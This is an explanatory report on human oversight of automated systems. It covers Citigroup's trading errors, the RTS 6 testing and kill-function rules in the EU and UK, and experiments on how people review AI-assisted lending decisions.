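These incidents are known because the controls failed. Neither the court opinions nor the regulators' notices give the number of wrong payments that six-eye approval stopped, or the number of baskets that traders cancelled after reading the pop-up. Readers cannot tell from incident reports alone whether a control stopped 990 of 1,000 errors or none of ten, because ten errors get through in both cases.

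Very large payment errors seem to be rare. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), a lawyer who worked on a brief in the Revlon appeal found five publicly reported mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each since 2014. The count excludes errors that banks caught or recovered quietly, and it does not show how many payments staff reviewed. The brief argued for leniency towards banks that send money by mistake, on the grounds that no amount of oversight can eliminate such errors while people are involved.

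The two Citigroup cases therefore show how an approval or a warning can fail, but a firm needs seeded cases to estimate how often that happens.

### Errors that begin in software

Both Citigroup errors began with a person filling in a form wrongly. An AI agent that prepares payments can also leave two fields empty or put a number in the wrong one, and its reviewer would then face the same kind of screen as Citibank's checker and approver. The reviewer might be even less able to spot the error. The trader in 2022 recognised the error because they knew what the position should have been, whereas someone who approves an agent's work may have no expectation of their own to compare it with.

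In another incident, in May 2021, Citigroup's order router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second while handling a client's order, without any similar keyboard error. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 14:27, and Citigroup's technology staff had stopped the router by 14:45, after it had generated more than a million orders. Four months earlier, staff had switched off some of the router's checks because another system already performed them, and a software bug had also disabled the control against duplicate orders. That control would have alerted the monitoring staff, so they received no warning. A test of monitoring should therefore include at least one fault that triggers no alert.

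## Algorithmic trading rules in Europe and the UK: yearly validation and the kill function

Since 3 January 2018, European and British firms that trade by algorithm have had a legal duty to test their systems, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. The duty was therefore already in force when Citigroup's router malfunctioned in 2021 and its trader sold the wrong basket in 2022. It comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 because it belongs to a series of regulatory technical standards. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the current British text is in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). RTS 6 is much more specific than the American rule that Knight broke, and it is probably the most detailed testing duty in finance. Of the existing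 financial rules, it should be the one most likely to make a firm prove that its operators can stop a system in time.

A firm cannot avoid RTS 6 by putting a person between the algorithm and the market. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. But the testing rules exempt algorithms that only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to execute the orders by hand. The European Commission wanted the tests to match an algorithm's potential effect on the market, and a person trading by hand does damage more slowly than a machine. The exemption also means nobody has to test whether that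 person would notice a bad recommendation.

### Staff skills and testing before launch

RTS 6 requires a firm to employ enough people who can manage and monitor its algorithms. The firm must specify the skills they need, keep those skills current through training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must be able to follow up on automatic alerts and have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

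The firm can choose how to evaluate these skills. A written test on the order system would probably satisfy the rule, but the desk that did not pass on the alerts about Citigroup's sale might well have done better on such a test than it did in practice. Bainbridge's argument that people learn a process by working with it is a good reason to use a simulator.

Before an algorithm goes live or changes substantially, the firm must test it by an established method, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The method must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off when necessary. A separate *conformance test* checks that the algorithm exchanges orders and data correctly with the trading venue. At launch, the firm sets limits on the algorithm's positions, the value and number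 of its orders, and the number of instruments and venues.

A firm must do most of the testing away from live trading, in an environment it uses only for testing and development. RTS 6 defines the live environment to include the software and hardware that traders use, so a faithful copy would include the traders' screens, which an interface trial needs. However, RTS 6 does not require the copy to be complete or a trader to use it.

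### The kill function and the five-second alert

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Operators need this information as much as the stop control, because if they can trace the orders to one algorithm, they can stop it and leave the others running. Otherwise, they must either stop everything or search for the source while the losses grow, as Knight's staff did.

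A firm's business continuity arrangements must include a policy on using the kill function, a way to shut down an algorithm, and a fallback for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must also train staff in the arrangements and consider a range of adverse scenarios, including staff being unavailable. A shutdown must not cause disorderly trading, which is a risk when other traders rely on the firm to buy and sell. The firm must review and test the arrangements every year.

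The trader in charge and a risk function must both monitor the algorithms in real time. The risk function must not report to that trader and must be able to challenge him or her. The head of a trading desk is not independent enough for the risk role, according to ESMA, and an IT department does not have the powers or tools for it.

The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the event, but the rules set no such limit for the people who receive it. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible". In the preamble, the European Commission added that this depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure.

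A firm can lose a lot of money even in five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, and Citigroup's router, at about 600 orders a second, could send 3,000 orders in that time. But the slower part of a handover usually comes after the alert. In Citigroup's 2022 sale, the alerts appeared within seconds and the trader cancelled almost 14 minutes later, so a faster alert would have made hardly any difference.

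RTS 6 contains one explicit test of whether people can act in time. The firm must periodically test its communication channels, including the procedures for contact outside trading hours, so that in an emergency staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. A firm could meet this duty with a round of phone calls, without asking anyone to make a decision.

### The yearly validation report

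Article 9 requires every firm to assess itself once a year and issue a validation report. The report covers the firm's algorithms and trading systems, how it governs and approves them, its business continuity arrangements, and its overall compliance with the law on algorithmic trading.

The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. Internal audit, if the firm has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy the deficiencies, but Article 9 sets no deadline.

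This route keeps the trading desk from assessing its own work and gives managers an independent basis for their approval. Its value still depends on the evidence in the report. For the kill function, an auditor may accept the engineers' test log, which does not include the time an operator needs to activate the function.

ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each relevant one and explain why. This makes a missing article easy to spot, but a firm can still write "compliant" beside Article 12, which covers the kill function, just because the software works.

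The yearly assessment must include at least two stress tests under Article 10, one using twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months and the other using twice its highest trading volume in that period. The position screen that fell behind at Knight might well have failed such a test.

The article's opening sentence requires more than these two exercises. The firm must test that its "procedures and controls" under Articles 12 to 18 can withstand increased order flows or market stress, and those articles include the kill function, business continuity and real-time monitoring. If a procedure depends on a person who reads alerts and decides what to do, it can withstand a doubled order flow only if that person can cope with the extra alerts. On this reading, firms already have to test their operators under stress every year. ESMA's discussion of the article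 covers only the systems' capacity to process messages and trades, so probably few firms or supervisors read it this way.

### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

In August 2025, more than seven years after RTS 6 began to apply, the FCA published its review of ten large, medium-sized and small principal trading firms, which trade on their own account. The reviewers read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6 and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. They then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas. This kind of review makes it easier to find a missing policy than to find an operator who reacts slowly.

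The self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018. They varied widely in detail, and larger firms wrote the most comprehensive ones. Some firms had not addressed certain parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Others had outdated policies. The FCA wanted firms to fix known deficiencies more efficiently.

Test records had similar gaps. Some firms tested their algorithms in simulated markets without a formal written policy, and poorly defined procedures for conformance testing sometimes led to poor record keeping. Even if these firms tested thoroughly, they cannot easily prove it to an auditor. Some simulations were also too simple or covered too few market conditions.

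The trading controls were better. All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. But it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for the controls, which is a problem because an operator may need to find the owner of a limit within minutes during an incident.

Two good practices from the review would be useful for testing operators. Some firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. Some also rechecked random samples of market-abuse alerts that staff had already closed, which directly tests how well people handle alerts. A firm could do the same with its real-time alerts, and this would probably be worthwhile where a few people handle many alerts, a problem the FCA found in market-abuse surveillance at some firms.

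The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and obtained attestations from some to make sure they would make progress. Its published findings do not mention the kill function or the yearly continuity test.

Banks have since come under similar scrutiny. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls as a key area in its 2 November update. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the regulator had found failures that led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring. A bank can look for such gaps by creating a fault in a test environment and checking whether anyone notices.

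### ESMA on testing, small changes and AI

ESMA's February 2026 briefing draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls by ESMA and national supervisors. The review followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets, which a mistaken sale by Citigroup had set off. The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain departures from it. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, nevertheless advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what EU supervisors expect, and suggests that British firms may find it helpful too.

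Firms have to retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA's examples include new order types, new markets and retraining a machine-learning component, as well as changes to alert triggers, risk thresholds and kill-switch logic, which affect the operator directly. The examples don't include a redesigned screen or a new monitoring team, although either could change how fast people respond. The list is not exhaustive, so a firm can treat these as material changes too.

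ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm whenever a change increases its average order size by at least 10%. Ten successive increases of 5% would make the orders 63% larger without triggering a test. The firm can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested rather than the previous one. The second increase would then trigger a test, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. Operators also come to see larger orders as normal if the orders grow a little every month, so a drill in January may not reliably predict how they would respond in October.

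RTS 6 does not mention AI, so ESMA relies on two of its articles. ESMA asks supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in the yearly validation. It also cites the rule that compliance staff must have a general understanding of how the algorithms operate, and concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. An explanation that compliance staff can study for a week may also be of little use to an operator who has a minute to decide. Trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the requirements for trading staff come mainly from RTS 6.

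ESMA's recommendations on warnings address several weaknesses in the Citigroup case. It recommends that overriding a soft block require active input, such as entering the order's details again, and that repeated soft blocks alert the monitoring staff. Retyping may expose a slip, but a trader who misunderstands a field could enter the same wrong number twice, so a firm should test the design with its traders before relying on it. ESMA also expects limits to apply to both the parent order and the running total of child orders, because an algorithm stuck in a loop can send many small orders that each look acceptable.

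The wording of RTS 6 does not appear to have changed in 2026 in the EU or the UK. The FCA last updated the British chapter on testing and monitoring on 23 October 2025, replacing some references to EU law in Article 9 with references to British rules but leaving the duties the same. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026), which lists the rule changes of June and July, does not mention RTS 6. In the EU, ESMA's briefing interprets the text without amending it. The new organisational rules that ESMA drafted in 2025 apply to trading venues, not to the firms that trade on them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025).

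### Which provisions require proof that people can act in time

| Provision of RTS 6 | What the firm has to test or show | Time limit for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skills (Article 3) | It evaluates skills regularly | None |
| Testing before launch (Article 5) | Staff can switch the algorithm off where necessary | None |
| Stress tests (Article 10) | Systems, procedures and controls withstand heavy trading | None |
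| Kill function (Article 12) | It can cancel open orders immediately | None for the decision to cancel |
| Business continuity (Article 14) | It tests its arrangements every year | None |
| Emergency contacts (Article 16) | Staff with authority can reach each other | "In time", without a number |
| Alerts (Article 16) | The system generates them within five seconds | "As soon as possible" for the response |

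A firm could therefore comply with each of these provisions, at least on a narrow reading, without measuring how long its operators take to stop an algorithm. Even the yearly continuity test need not involve the kill function, since a firm might practise moving its trading system to a back-up site instead.

Article 12 can arguably be read more strictly, because it requires the *firm* to be able to cancel its orders immediately, and a firm whose staff need 20 minutes to find someone with permission cannot do that in any useful sense. However, "immediately" seems to describe how fast the cancellation must take effect once somebody has decided on it. RTS 6 covers that decision separately, in less strict language on monitoring. Under the existing rules, a firm that wants to be safe under both readings can time its operators in a drill during the yearly continuity test, and the risk function can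 include the result in the validation report.

### What a kill-function drill should record

For a realistic drill, operators should use copies of their normal screens, connected to a simulated exchange in the test environment. Firms already need to be able to replay order and transaction data for market-abuse surveillance, so recordings of a busy day can provide the background activity. The risk function sets the time budget beforehand. A tester then introduces a fault without telling the operators what it is or when it will start.

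Suppose that the time budget is five minutes and the fault is an algorithm that keeps repeating an order. A record of the drill might look like this:

| Event | Time since the fault began | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The alert appears | 0:04 | Alert log |
| The operator opens the alert | 0:50 | Screen recording |
| The operator identifies the algorithm | 2:10 | Observer's notes |
| A manager approves the stop | 5:10 | Phone recording |
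| The operator uses the kill function | 5:20 | System log |
| The simulated exchange confirms the last cancellation | 5:22 | Exchange messages |
| A trader takes charge of the remaining position | 9:30 | Observer's notes |

The alert met its five-second deadline and the kill function took two seconds, so both would pass a control test. The handover still exceeded its time limit by 22 seconds. The operator spent three minutes trying to reach a manager. If the firm had let operators stop an algorithm without approval, the drill could have ended after 2 minutes and 22 seconds. The firm would have to repeat the drill to confirm this, because operators who must decide alone may take longer.

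The record also needs to identify the participants, their normal roles and shifts, and who selected them. It should list the versions of the algorithm, the screen and the alert settings, so that the firm can tell when a later change has made the result out of date. An operator who halts the whole firm within a minute has met the time budget but may have caused a different kind of damage, so the record should also state which orders the operator cancelled, including any unrelated to the fault, and what the firm bought or sold before the stop.

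For the same reason, some drills should contain no fault. A busy but normal market is enough to show whether operators stop algorithms needlessly, as they might if every previous drill ended with the kill function. Other drills can exclude the person who usually decides, since RTS 6 already requires the firm to plan for absent staff. If the algorithm comes from a vendor, the firm should run the drill without the vendor's help. ESMA expects contracts to let the firm suspend the algorithm unconditionally, and a drill can show whether the staff on duty are able to do so.

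Even a good drill is imperfect evidence. The operators know they are in an exercise with no real money at stake, so they may be more alert and more willing to stop trading than on an ordinary day. A test environment also cannot reveal that an operator's account lacks the right permission in the live system, so engineers need to check that separately, for example after trading has closed.

### Proportionality and automatic limits

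Firms can reasonably object to applying all of this everywhere. RTS 6 ties many of its duties to the nature, scale and complexity of the business, and its annex lists factors to consider, such as the number of algorithms, traders and markets, the speed of trading and the firm's profits. At a firm with six employees and one slow strategy, the trader who watches the algorithm may also have written it. That trader will understand a fault sooner than a monitoring desk would, and an elaborate drill could occupy the whole staff for a day. ESMA accepts that firms with simpler trading may need less extensive tests. FESE (2021), which represents exchanges, not trading firms, told ESMA that the framework had proved efficient and that any changes should be limited and targeted.

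Small firms are also more vulnerable to absences, because they have fewer people to take over when somebody is ill or on holiday. Running fewer, simpler drills makes more sense than dropping them. A small firm could test one fault, with the usual trader absent, in under an hour.

The case for automatic limits is stronger. RTS 6 requires price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and message limits, all of which act before an order reaches the market, sooner than any operator could. RTS 6 also requires a *throttle*, which disables a trading system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times. The system then stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. If the operator does nothing, trading remains stopped, whereas with a kill function it would have continued.

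After a throttle stops the system, someone still has to judge whether it is safe to restart. Staff who have seen many harmless stops may restart it out of habit, as Citigroup's traders dismissed their pop-up. A drill can test for this by giving staff a system that stopped because of a real fault that hasn't been fixed.

Some errors will also get past the automatic limits, as part of Citigroup's mistaken sale did. The FCA acknowledged that many of the ten firms had strong controls on their orders, but insisted that they must also test their algorithms properly before deployment. Strong controls don't remove the need to test operators either. If the limits stop the fastest and largest errors, operators must catch the slower ones that look more like normal trading, so a firm should base its drills on those.

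## Experiments on people who review automated lending decisions

Credit officers seldom find out which of their decisions were mistakes, because a borrower may default a year after a wrong approval, and an applicant who was wrongly refused goes elsewhere. Researchers therefore give reviewers applications whose outcomes the researchers already know. They can then count how many of a system's errors a reviewer corrects and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes.

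Nearly all of this research concerns human-in-the-loop arrangements. In three of the trials, reviewers did worse than they would have done by always following the system. Results from studies at working lenders have been more favourable to reviewers, and the difference seems to depend largely on what reviewers know that the system does not.

### Agreement, accuracy and the system alone

Imagine a system that decides 100 loan applications and gets 90 of them right. Three reviewers check its work:

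| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Agreement with the system | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 86 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 94% | 94 |

Reviewer A agrees with every decision the system makes and so adds nothing. Reviewer B would score highest on a test that counted only errors caught, but leaves the lender worse off than having no reviewer. Agreement rates don't show how much a reviewer helps, because Reviewer C agrees with the system almost as often as A does.

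A trial can also overstate B's value if it leaves out how the system performs alone. If B would get only 75 decisions right unaided, comparing B with and without the system shows an improvement of 11 decisions, even though the lender would do better using the system alone. A useful trial therefore reports results on the same applications for the person alone, the person with the system, and the system alone.

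Accuracy can mislead because it gives wrong approvals and wrong refusals equal weight, so the two need to be counted separately. If a default costs the lender €5,000 and a lost good customer costs €500, a reviewer who changes ten approvals to refusals and is right about only one saves the lender €5,000 and loses it €4,500. The lender gains €500, but nine creditworthy people go without a loan.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

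The EU AI Act relies on human oversight to limit discrimination by high-risk systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources.

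In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public as loan applicants and lent each of them 100 points, worth €4.30. An investment turned the 100 points into 300, and each borrower then decided how many to pay back. On average they repaid 108. For the hiring task, the same people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes.

The researchers used this behaviour to train two AI systems for each task. The "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality, which made it less accurate. In a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues report that the generic lending system was 91.7% accurate and the fair one 84.5%.

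Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third of them worked without AI, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid the bankers according to what one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

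| Task and system | Professionals alone | Professionals with the system | The system's choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The lending figures are points repaid per 100 lent, and the hiring figures are numbers of correct sums. Working alone, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and neither system improved their choices. Even when a system's grades favoured one applicant most strongly, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

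The gap between the professionals and the systems is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers trained the systems on the same pool of 528 people that the professionals chose from, and did not set aside a test group. They acknowledge that this may overstate how well the systems would work on new applicants. The professionals also had little financial incentive to do better, because always following the generic lending system would have earned them only about 43 cents more.

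### What the professionals followed instead

The professionals did not remove the discrimination. Those working without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic system, which favoured men and Germans, it became a bias against women, most clearly among male professionals, and Italian applicants also fared worse. These results combine lending and hiring decisions. The effect on lending alone is less certain, because bankers working without AI showed no preference by gender or nationality and put more weight on income.

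Oversight was of some use, however. The generic system alone strongly favoured men, and people who ignored it almost half the time must have weakened that preference, along with the effect of its useful advice. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, so nothing suggests that they singled out the discriminatory recommendations. The 45% override rate came from people who paid little attention to the system, whether its advice was good or bad, so a similar rate at a bank would not prove that its staff were vigilant.

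The professionals' choices partly reflected their own preferences. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one. Excluding gender and nationality from the software therefore removed its bias but did not reduce the reviewers' own.

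In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also believed they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI, but the experiment's results do not support this.

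A staff survey would not have detected any of this. Professionals who said they relied on the AI had not followed it more often than the others. Users of the generic system and users of the fair system rated their systems equally fair, even though the researchers had explained to each group how its system worked.

The experiment cannot show whether the bankers overlooked the discrimination or accepted it because they were paid for repayments. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) comes closer to answering this. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided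 the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics.

Chan reads this as wilful ignorance. An explanation that a lender's reviewer must click to see may therefore protect nobody if the reviewer has a financial reason not to look at it.

### Whether people can judge a prediction

An older experiment helps to explain why the Joint Research Centre's professionals ignored good advice, because it tested whether people can tell good advice from bad. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 40 profiles of borrowers and estimated the risk of default in steps of 10%. The profiles came from 300 loans that LendingClub, a US online lender,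 made in 2015. Each profile gave seven facts, such as the borrower's income and credit score and the loan's interest rate. A statistical model predicted the risk of default from the same facts.

Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of default and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A prediction of 10% scores 0.99 if the borrower repays and 0.19 if the borrower defaults. A prediction of 50% scores 0.75 either way.

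| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.757 |
| The model's prediction, then the loan's actual outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| The model's prediction | 0.802 |
| The profile first, then the model's prediction after they had made their own estimate | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

One other group saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and another found the prediction already filled in as their answer. Neither scored significantly differently from the group that saw only the prediction. The model helped people, but no group did as well as the model.

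Because 26% of the loans ended in default, a person who answered 30% for every borrower without reading any profiles would have scored about 0.806. That is better than the participants who worked alone and slightly better than those who saw the model's prediction. Participants may not have known the default rate, but a bank's staff would. A bank that runs a similar test should include a simple rule like this as a benchmark.

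After the task, participants rated their own confidence and the model's accuracy. Each had seen a different set of loans, so the model had been more accurate for some people than for others. People who had seen better predictions did not rate the model higher in any group. They rated it lower in two groups: those who made their own estimate first and those who found the prediction already filled in. In both of these groups, the more confident participants also did worse.

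People did not generally rely more on the model when its predictions were better. The group that saw explanations did so for loans, which is mildly encouraging. But when Green and Chen ran the same experiment with predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial, explanations had the opposite effect. One favourable result is weak evidence when there are so many groups and comparisons.

Predicting default is also only part of a credit officer's job. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) argue that better predictions don't necessarily produce better decisions, because a risk score can make people pay more attention to risk and less to other goals. For example, officers at a lender that wants to serve first-time borrowers might become more cautious after it installs a more accurate model.

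### Simpler signals and delayed advice

If people misuse a precise prediction, a lender can give them a less precise one. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists approved or refused simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's score as a probability, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on their group.

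The yes/no signal with the 50% threshold worked best. Specialists who saw it were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 4 points more accurate than those with the full score. They also decided about 7% faster than the group with the full score.

Less information led to better decisions, probably because many specialists gave the AI too little weight. Such a specialist might refuse an applicant with a 60% score, even though the score justifies approval. When the AI shows only a "yes", the specialist can't distinguish that applicant from one with a 90% score and is more willing to approve.

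The specialists were still less accurate than the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible use of the information. In their experiment, the application contained nothing useful that the AI had not already used, so the best possible use was to follow the AI. The figures imply that the AI alone would have been about 6 points more accurate than the specialists who had the yes/no signal.

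This makes the design risky for a bank that employs reviewers to catch faults. A yes/no signal works by increasing agreement, and it might also increase agreement with wrong recommendations. The 50% threshold also suits an experiment that pays the same for both kinds of correct decision, but a bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would need a higher threshold. Before adopting such a screen, the bank should test it with a system that has a known fault.

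Another option is a mild form of forced delay, in which the system withholds its advice until the reviewer has made a judgement. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who made their own estimate first had the best results of any group. Part of the benefit came from practice, as these participants seem to have learned from the model's earlier predictions. Even their first estimates scored 0.799 on average, well above the 0.757 of people who never saw the model. The drawback is that reviewers have to enter every decision twice, and a busy officer may start typing anything in the first box to reach the second.

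In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who were told after each answer whether the borrower had defaulted scored lower than those who saw only the algorithm's prediction. Many of them began to give all-or-nothing answers, like the outcomes they were shown. After the first loan, they predicted a risk of 0% almost three times as often as before.

The bankers in the European experiment had asked for feedback. The European Commission's summary of that research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance. The two findings are compatible if the feedback covers many decisions. An officer who learns that 8% of 300 approved borrowers defaulted can compare that rate with the predicted one, whereas the outcome of one loan is mostly luck.

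### Studies in which reviewers added something

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators reviewed loan applications with either limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either one alone, although the size of the advantage varied among the four arrangements.

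The evaluators succeeded in the same way as reviewer C. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from a fairly small set of errors that the evaluators corrected. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Useful overrides tended to come when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Showing evaluators these reasons helped them choose better cases to disagree about, without making them disagree much more often. The lender refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

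Wang and colleagues found that evaluators who judged applications differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but that this difference alone did not improve decisions. A bank that adds a reviewer just to get a second opinion may therefore see more overrides without reducing errors.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found a similar result at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and gender bias fell. This further supports providing explanations, but the evidence is not fully independent because Lu and Zhang also worked on the other experiment.

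These results contradict the earlier ones less than they appear to. In the three trials where the system did better alone, reviewers had essentially the same information as the system, so they could improve on its decisions only by weighing that information better, which statistical models do well. A reviewer who has a bank statement that the model has never processed has a better chance of improving on its decision.

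Evidence from LendingClub, whose loans Green and Chen used, supports this explanation. The lender randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which let staff review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that verified borrowers received significantly higher interest rates. The staff's rate changes predicted later defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted, so the staff had apparently detected real risk. The random selection makes this evidence more persuasive than an ordinary comparison of reviewed and unreviewed loans, although researchers did not design it as an experiment.

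The reviewers' working conditions matter too. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines *soft information* in small business lending, which is what an officer learns about a borrower that is hard to turn into data. When the lender judged its officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved, their soft information became more valuable, but the effects of mental fatigue and of reluctance to use the algorithm also got worse. These are field data rather than a trial, so something else about the officers or their borrowers might explain part of the pattern.

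A human reviewer can be useful even without changing the quality of decisions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, reports that giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality. Customers were more likely to follow advice from the banker and the AI together than from the AI alone, especially on riskier decisions, and they ended up better off. A bank could reasonably keep the banker for this reason, but the result is not evidence that the banker catches errors.

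### What a bank can infer from these trials

Green and Chen's participants were lay people who described themselves as, at best, moderately familiar with lending, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well a credit officer would predict default. Their difficulty in judging the model is more likely to apply to credit officers, because the European professionals and the American loan specialists also made poor use of good advice.

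Recruiting professionals does not solve the problem if the task does not use their expertise. A banker's training does not help predict how much of €12.90 a stranger will return in a game, which may be why the European bankers did no better than chance. The trial is better evidence of how professionals respond to a recommendation than of how well they lend, and it does not show that they choose real borrowers at random.

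Short sessions leave out most of what makes review difficult in practice. The Europeans made 12 choices, and the American specialists needed about an hour for the survey. Bainbridge's warning about attention concerned people who watch for rare events over long periods, and a credit officer may process hundreds of sound recommendations between two serious errors. Months of experience with the same system could make the officer better at recognising its weaknesses or more inclined to trust it blindly, and an hour-long trial cannot show which.

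Historical loan data also show repayment only for loans that lenders granted. Green and Chen used loans that LendingClub had issued, and Dreyfuss and Hoong used applications that Home Credit had approved. Neither trial could therefore measure how well reviewers identify and approve good applicants whom a lender would have refused. Much of the harm from a biased system would fall on these applicants.

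The findings transfer only partly to other kinds of review. A credit officer cannot know which borrowers will lose their jobs next year, so some loans default even though approving them was not a mistake. A payment to the wrong account is always an error, and the reviewer can often detect it by checking a document, so people may be better at reviewing an AI agent's payments than they were at reviewing loans in these trials. Reviewers of fraud and money-laundering alerts see cases that the system has already selected as suspicious, and they spend much of the day closing false alarms. The risk to test for is that they dismiss alerts too quickly, and trials on loan approvals provide little evidence about that.

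### Designing a firm's own trial

A lender can start with past applications whose outcomes it knows and which it did not use to train the system. It should randomly assign credit officers to work with the current screen, with a proposed new screen, or without the system. Scoring the system alone on the same applications takes little extra work and lets the lender compare its decisions with the officers'. The results of the group without the system also indicate how well officers would work if the lender had to fall back on manual review.

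The applications should include seeded cases, which contain a deliberate error, and the testers should record how an officer could discover each error. For example, the payslip in the file may contradict the income that the system used. If nothing the officer can see shows the error, missing it is due to a gap in the process, not the officer's carelessness. Most of the other recommendations should be correct, so that overriding at random worsens an officer's results.

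To test for discrimination, the lender can prepare pairs of applications that are identical except for gender or nationality and give the two applications in each pair to different officers. If the officers working with the system treat the two applications differently, the other groups' results help to show whether the difference came from the software or the staff. Both need checking because, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fair system did not change the professionals' own preferences.

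The trial should use the officers' real screens and run for a full shift with a normal queue. The lender should place some errors in the first hour and some in the last to see whether fatigue matters. Officers should keep their usual targets and bonuses, because Chan's participants changed their behaviour when their pay depended on repayment. The group should include new and long-serving staff, because less experienced specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's trial did worse without AI and gained more from it.

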